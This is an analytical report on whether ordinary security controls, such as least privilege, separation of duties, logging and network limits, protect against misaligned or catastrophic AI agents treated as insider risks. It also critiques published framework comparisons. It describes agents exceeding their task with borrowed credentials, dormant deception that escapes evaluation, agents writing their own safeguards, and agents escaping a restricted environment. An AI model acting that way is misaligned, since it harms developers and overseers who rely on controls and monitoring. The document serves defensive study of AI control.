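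None of the founders is an AI safety organisation. MITRE and ISO are not among them, although Rob van der Veer, who led the meeting, has worked on ISO's and Europe's AI security standards. The International Telecommunication Union and the Aspen Institute, a US policy organisation, sent representatives, and journalists, academics and government officials also attended. Some attendees may have cared about catastrophic risk. The meeting followed the Chatham House rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, so a suggestion would be hard to trace to the person who made it.

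MOSAIC can't order its members to change their documents, and it doesn't plan to write another framework. Its influence would come from shared definitions. If the members agree that "security" means protection against attackers, a model that causes harm without an attacker becomes a "safety" problem, and bodies that write only about security can easily justify leaving it out. A wider definition would make it easier for them to cover the annex's subject. The Alliance takes part in MOSAIC and has a project that needs the wider definition, but there is no public evidence that it has argued for one.

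The AI Exchange has also introduced a taxonomy that links terms and controls across the members' documents, according to the SANS Institute's announcement of MOSAIC. If the Alliance added its finished annex to the taxonomy, someone reading OWASP's advice on kill switches could follow a link to a procedure for testing them. MOSAIC says it is open to any "mature initiative working seriously on AI security". The SL5 Task Force might qualify, since it has published a security standard. A safety research group without one would probably have to take part through an existing member.

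## Whether ordinary security controls already cover catastrophic cases

Many standards that leave out catastrophic risk still recommend safeguards that would restrain a disobedient AI agent, such as tight permissions and human approval. If those safeguards work whatever the agent's motives, it may not matter much that a standard never mentions weapons or loss of control, because a company that followed ordinary security advice would already have the protection.

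### The overlap argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Anyone who wants to do serious harm through an organisation's computers has to take particular steps, such as using an account, opening a file, running code or sending data out.
2. Ordinary controls block or record those steps without regard to motive.
3. A control that stops a criminal or a disloyal employee from taking a step will also stop a misaligned model from taking it.
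4. Organisations already have commercial reasons to adopt these controls.

If all four hold, a clause on catastrophic risk adds little protection.

In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), security agencies from five countries support the first two premises. They call AI systems "fundamentally IT systems" and advise against treating AI security as a separate discipline, because established methods such as access management and defence in depth apply to it. ISACA, the professional association for IT auditors and security managers, argues in *The unwitting accomplice behind the modern insider threat* that an AI system can cause a catastrophe without a motive if it has excessive permissions, poor oversight and weak identity controls.

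Some AI safety researchers accept the third premise. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues wrote *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) for the AI Policy Network and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. They reduce the US government's definitions of insider risk to authorised access and harmful action, whether intentional or not. An AI model on a classified network can meet both criteria, so they call its risk "functionally indistinguishable" from a human insider's. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) discusses a worked example, about a company called RobotCorp, that avoids the dispute over alignment. It assumes that the AI is misaligned and relies on monitoring and controls to detect anything harmful it does. Ee and colleagues had recommended insider security in 2023, partly because it protects against unknown risks as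 well as known ones.

However, Pistillo and colleagues do not conclude that existing rules are enough. Most of the insider-risk rules they examined refer to "a person" or "personnel", so a programme that vets and monitors staff may not cover a model doing the same job, even if the programme's controls work regardless of motive.

The five countries' agencies also warn that governance designed for people doesn't always work for AI agents, and that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. They list strategic deception among the risks and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They trust ordinary controls only with that restriction, which a frontier developer ignores if it lets agents work on its training software.

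### An agent with an engineer's credentials

Suppose a frontier developer asks an AI agent to fix a fault in the software that schedules its training runs, and gives it an engineer's credentials to save time. After an hour, the agent starts opening files from an unrelated project and changing settings on machines that have nothing to do with the fault. The security team doesn't know whether an attacker has hijacked the agent, somebody worded the task badly, or the model is pursuing an objective of its own.

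The logs show only the engineer's name, so it is hard even to tell that an agent is responsible. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile recommends traceable identities, which would prevent this. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that each agent should have its own cryptographic keys. The operator should keep a register of approved agents, compare it regularly with the agents actually running, and refuse any key that isn't on it. This is ordinary account management, and cutting off an agent's account works much like cutting off an employee's.

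The vetting an employee goes through before getting an account is harder to reproduce for an AI. Martin and Mercer compared human and AI insiders in *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025); Martin once ran the British government body that advises on protective security. They found no direct AI equivalent for checks on identity documents, criminal records or work history. The nearest substitutes are test results and the developer's description of the model. Unlike an employee, a single approved model can also run as hundreds of agents, and one update can change them all. Martin and Mercer warn that an update adds risk if it doesn't get the same scrutiny as the original model.

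Least privilege, the rule that a user gets only the access a task requires, carries over best. ETSI's standard already applies it to AI systems. An agent that repairs scheduling software doesn't need another project's files, so tight permissions would end its detour at the first refusal, whatever caused the detour. The limits can be tighter than for engineers, who tend to accumulate access as they change roles, because an agent can receive new permissions for each task and lose them afterwards. But least privilege protects much less when the task itself is sensitive. An agent assigned to improve the training software needs permission to change it, and that permission also allows harmful changes.

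Separation of duties means that nobody can complete a sensitive action alone. NIST's SP 800-53 applies this control to the duties of individuals. The five countries' agencies adapt it to AI agents by assigning planning, reading and acting to different agents. They recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve actions with high stakes.

Two human colleagues may overlook different things, but two copies of one model may overlook the same ones. If *q* is the chance that one reviewer misses a harmful change, and *r* is the correlation between the two reviewers' misses, the chance that both miss it is:

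P(both miss) = q² + r × q(1 − q)

If each reviewer misses 5% of harmful changes (*q* = 5%), two independent reviewers would both miss 0.25%. If the correlation between their misses were 0.5, they would both miss about 2.6%, and at a correlation of 1 the second reviewer adds nothing. Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different vendors check each other, which should lower the correlation. But a frontier developer may not want to show its training code to a rival's model, so it would probably need human reviewers for its most sensitive work.

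Network limits affect people and AI systems in much the same way, including SP 800-53's control against data leaks and the cap that the SL5 standard adds. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the five countries' agencies also want a person to approve outgoing network traffic and other actions where an error would have serious consequences. These limits could work better on an agent than on an engineer, who can leave the building with a research method in their head. If many copies of an agent are running, the company has to set the limit for all of them together. It also has to make sure the limit holds, since OpenAI's agents escaped from a restricted environment before they broke into Hugging Face.

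ETSI's standard calls for operators to analyse logs for unexpected behaviour. In the example, good logs would show when the agent left its task and what it changed. A company can also record more about an agent than about an employee, including its intermediate reasoning and some of its internal states. The agencies caution that these records can be long and repetitive, and that agents can work faster than people can monitor them.

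How much the logs reveal depends on the kind of misalignment. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes agents whose behaviour drifts gradually from agents whose misalignment stays dormant until a particular condition occurs. Logs covering many sessions can reveal drift, but a dormant problem leaves nothing unusual to record until the condition occurs. The survey also argues that no test before deployment can detect the dormant kind. This follows from its definition of them as agents that behave correctly under evaluation, and real models may be less consistent. Developers also have an advantage over employers, because they can quickly run a great many automated tests on a model.

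When the team responds to the incident, speed and numbers become important. The number of actions that take place before anyone intervenes is:

actions = copies × actions per second × seconds until containment

NIST's profile recommends reducing a misbehaving system's access, but people may be too slow to do this by hand when many agents are acting quickly. In half an hour, 200 agents that each act once a second complete 360,000 actions, while an engineer who takes one action a minute completes 30. The five countries' agencies recommend automatically reducing an agent's permissions when it does something unexpected.

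After an incident, a company can replace an engineer, but restarting an agent brings back the same model. If the behaviour came from the model's training, every other copy could behave the same way, including those that customers use. A security team can suspend one account, but it may well lack the authority to withdraw the company's best model.

### Where the insider comparison breaks down

Employers also rely on deterrence. An engineer tempted to steal a model knows that doing so could lead to dismissal or prison. Martin and Mercer think it unclear whether an AI system could meaningfully be held accountable, and they direct deterrence at the outsiders who might plant or manipulate an AI insider. The second premise is therefore only partly true, because vetting and deterrence depend on motive, and they are the parts of insider security that carry over least well to AI systems.

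A bigger difference is that a frontier developer may have agents write some of the software for its controls, such as permission checks, logging tools and shutdown systems. Companies guard against a disloyal engineer on the security team by having colleagues review the code. With agents, the author and the reviewer could be copies of the same model, and they could produce more code than people have time to read.

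The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want operators to forbid agents from changing their own privileges and to deny them write access to logs. These rules apply while an agent runs, but they don't cover who may write the next version of the software that enforces them. A standard could add a control for this, such as requiring people to review every change an agent makes to permission, logging or shutdown software. Most writers of security standards have little reason to think of such a control, because their readers usually buy this software from another company.

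People and AI systems can also cause harm together. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* compares the RobotCorp example with British government guidance on human insiders and shows that the example ignored two possibilities. An AI system could influence employees or make a malicious one more capable, and it could help someone else gain access to the company's systems. A company that runs separate programmes for staff and AI could easily overlook both.

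### What ordinary controls leave open

Defending against state attackers mostly takes stronger controls, not different kinds, and an ordinary standard usually lets each organisation choose how strong its controls are. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) reports that even leading developers have acknowledged that they can't yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as employees working with a state's intelligence service. A company can therefore have every kind of control the standard lists and still lose its model to a state. If a clause named the attacker, the company would at least know how strong its controls need to be.

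The fourth premise, about commercial reasons, is weakest when the harm falls on outsiders. Suppose a control costs $10 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a serious incident by one percentage point. If the incident would cost the company $200 million, the control saves it an expected $2 million a year, so the company has no financial reason to buy it. If the same incident would also cost other people $5 billion, the control saves them an expected $50 million a year. Ordinary risk assessment can leave out that $50 million, because it often counts only harm to the organisation and its customers. Legal liability would shift some of the outsiders' losses to the company, but a company can't pay damages larger than its assets.

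Access control does little against a customer who misuses a model, because someone who pays for an account and asks for help with a pathogen is an authorised user doing what the account permits. Most conventional controls address what Ee and colleagues called "effect on model" rather than "effect on world", the harm that people do with a model. Customer identity checks and usage limits help somewhat against that harm, but the main protection has to come from the model's refusals and from filters on its inputs and outputs. CoSAI excludes most of that work as content safety.

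Finally, someone has to decide whether to continue training a model and whether to release it. Security controls are generally designed to make a system run safely, on the assumption that it will run. If they stop it, the purpose is to repair and restart it. Ee and colleagues examined the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made in July 2023 and found that they lacked, among other things, a review before deployment tied to the results of risk assessments. Tighter permissions can't substitute for such a review, because no permission setting determines whether a model is too dangerous to build. NIST's draft misuse guidelines addressed this decision by advising developers to halt work on a dangerous model if they couldn't protect its weights.

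The argument that ordinary security controls already cover catastrophic cases is fairly strong for an agent that exceeds its task inside a company, where least privilege and network limits provide most of the protection. It may also be right about priorities, since a developer that keeps model weights on laptops would gain more from fixing that than from reading a clause about catastrophe. The argument is much weaker for the other cases, and for agents that write their own safeguards it depends on controls that few standards contain.

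### Published comparisons of frameworks

If ordinary security frameworks covered catastrophic cases, comparisons of their contents should show it. The clearest comparison is in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), by Chang, Saade and colleagues. They all work for Cisco, which sells security products, and they wrote the report to introduce its framework.

| Subject | MITRE ATLAS | NIST attack taxonomy | OWASP | AI companies' guidelines | Cisco |
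|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI security | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Content safety | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Supply chain | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Whole life cycle | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Images, audio and other media | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Multiple agents and tools | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Unified integration | No | Partly | No | No | Yes |

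Cisco chose the rows of the comparison, and only Cisco gets "Yes" in all of them. One row, "Unified integration", closely resembles Cisco's description of its own product. Cisco also gave itself a "Yes" for multiple agents and tools before it had published its separate taxonomy for agents. Chang and colleagues fault ATLAS for not prescribing controls, but acknowledge that their own first release doesn't comprehensively map its threats to controls.

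The table has no row for state attackers, loss of control or decisions to stop. All 19 top-level objectives in Cisco's framework are goals of an attacker. But the framework does cover one catastrophic risk that CoSAI, which Cisco helped to found, leaves out. "Weapons / CBRN Risks" is one of its 25 categories of harmful content, in the same group as profanity and harassment. This gives companies a reason to filter for the subject, but the framework doesn't indicate that it is more serious than the other categories.

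Other comparisons also tend to favour the framework they introduce. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) claims "coverage advantages" for its own taxonomy over ATLAS, OWASP's list for language models and a European list of threats. *MCP-38* (2026) classifies threats to the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to tools. It rates both OWASP lists as partial coverage and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as none, but NIST did not write that framework as a list of technical threats. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) identifies five attacks missing from ATLAS. They include conventional threats such as stealing prompts, inferring private attributes from a model, and a hardware attack called Rowhammer.

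*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) is the nearest thing to an independent comparison. It scores 16 frameworks on 193 threats to groups of AI agents, and OWASP's work on agents came first, with 65.3% coverage. The researchers submitted the paper in response to NIST's January questions about agents. Their organisation, Crew Scaler, was applying for non-profit status and was not promoting a framework of its own.

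That percentage probably overstates OWASP's coverage. The averages that Nguyen and colleagues report suggest a scale from 1 to 3, on which 65.3% of the maximum is an average score of about 1.96. But a framework that covered nothing would still get 33% on that scale. If no coverage counts as 0%, OWASP's coverage is about 48%, which fits better with their statement that no framework covers most of any category.

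The list of threats is also open to question. Nguyen and colleagues used generative AI to produce about 1,700 candidate threats, and a specialist in AI agents reviewed them before the team arrived at the final 193. To avoid repeating what NIST had published, they told the AI to explain how each threat differed from those already documented for single models. NIST's documents were therefore likely to score badly on the threats that remained.

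None of their nine categories is about mass-casualty weapons, state attackers or decisions to stop training. The category with the lowest average score across the 16 frameworks was non-determinism, the tendency of agents to act differently when given the same task. If a security team can't reproduce what the agent with the engineer's credentials did, it will find it harder to work out why.
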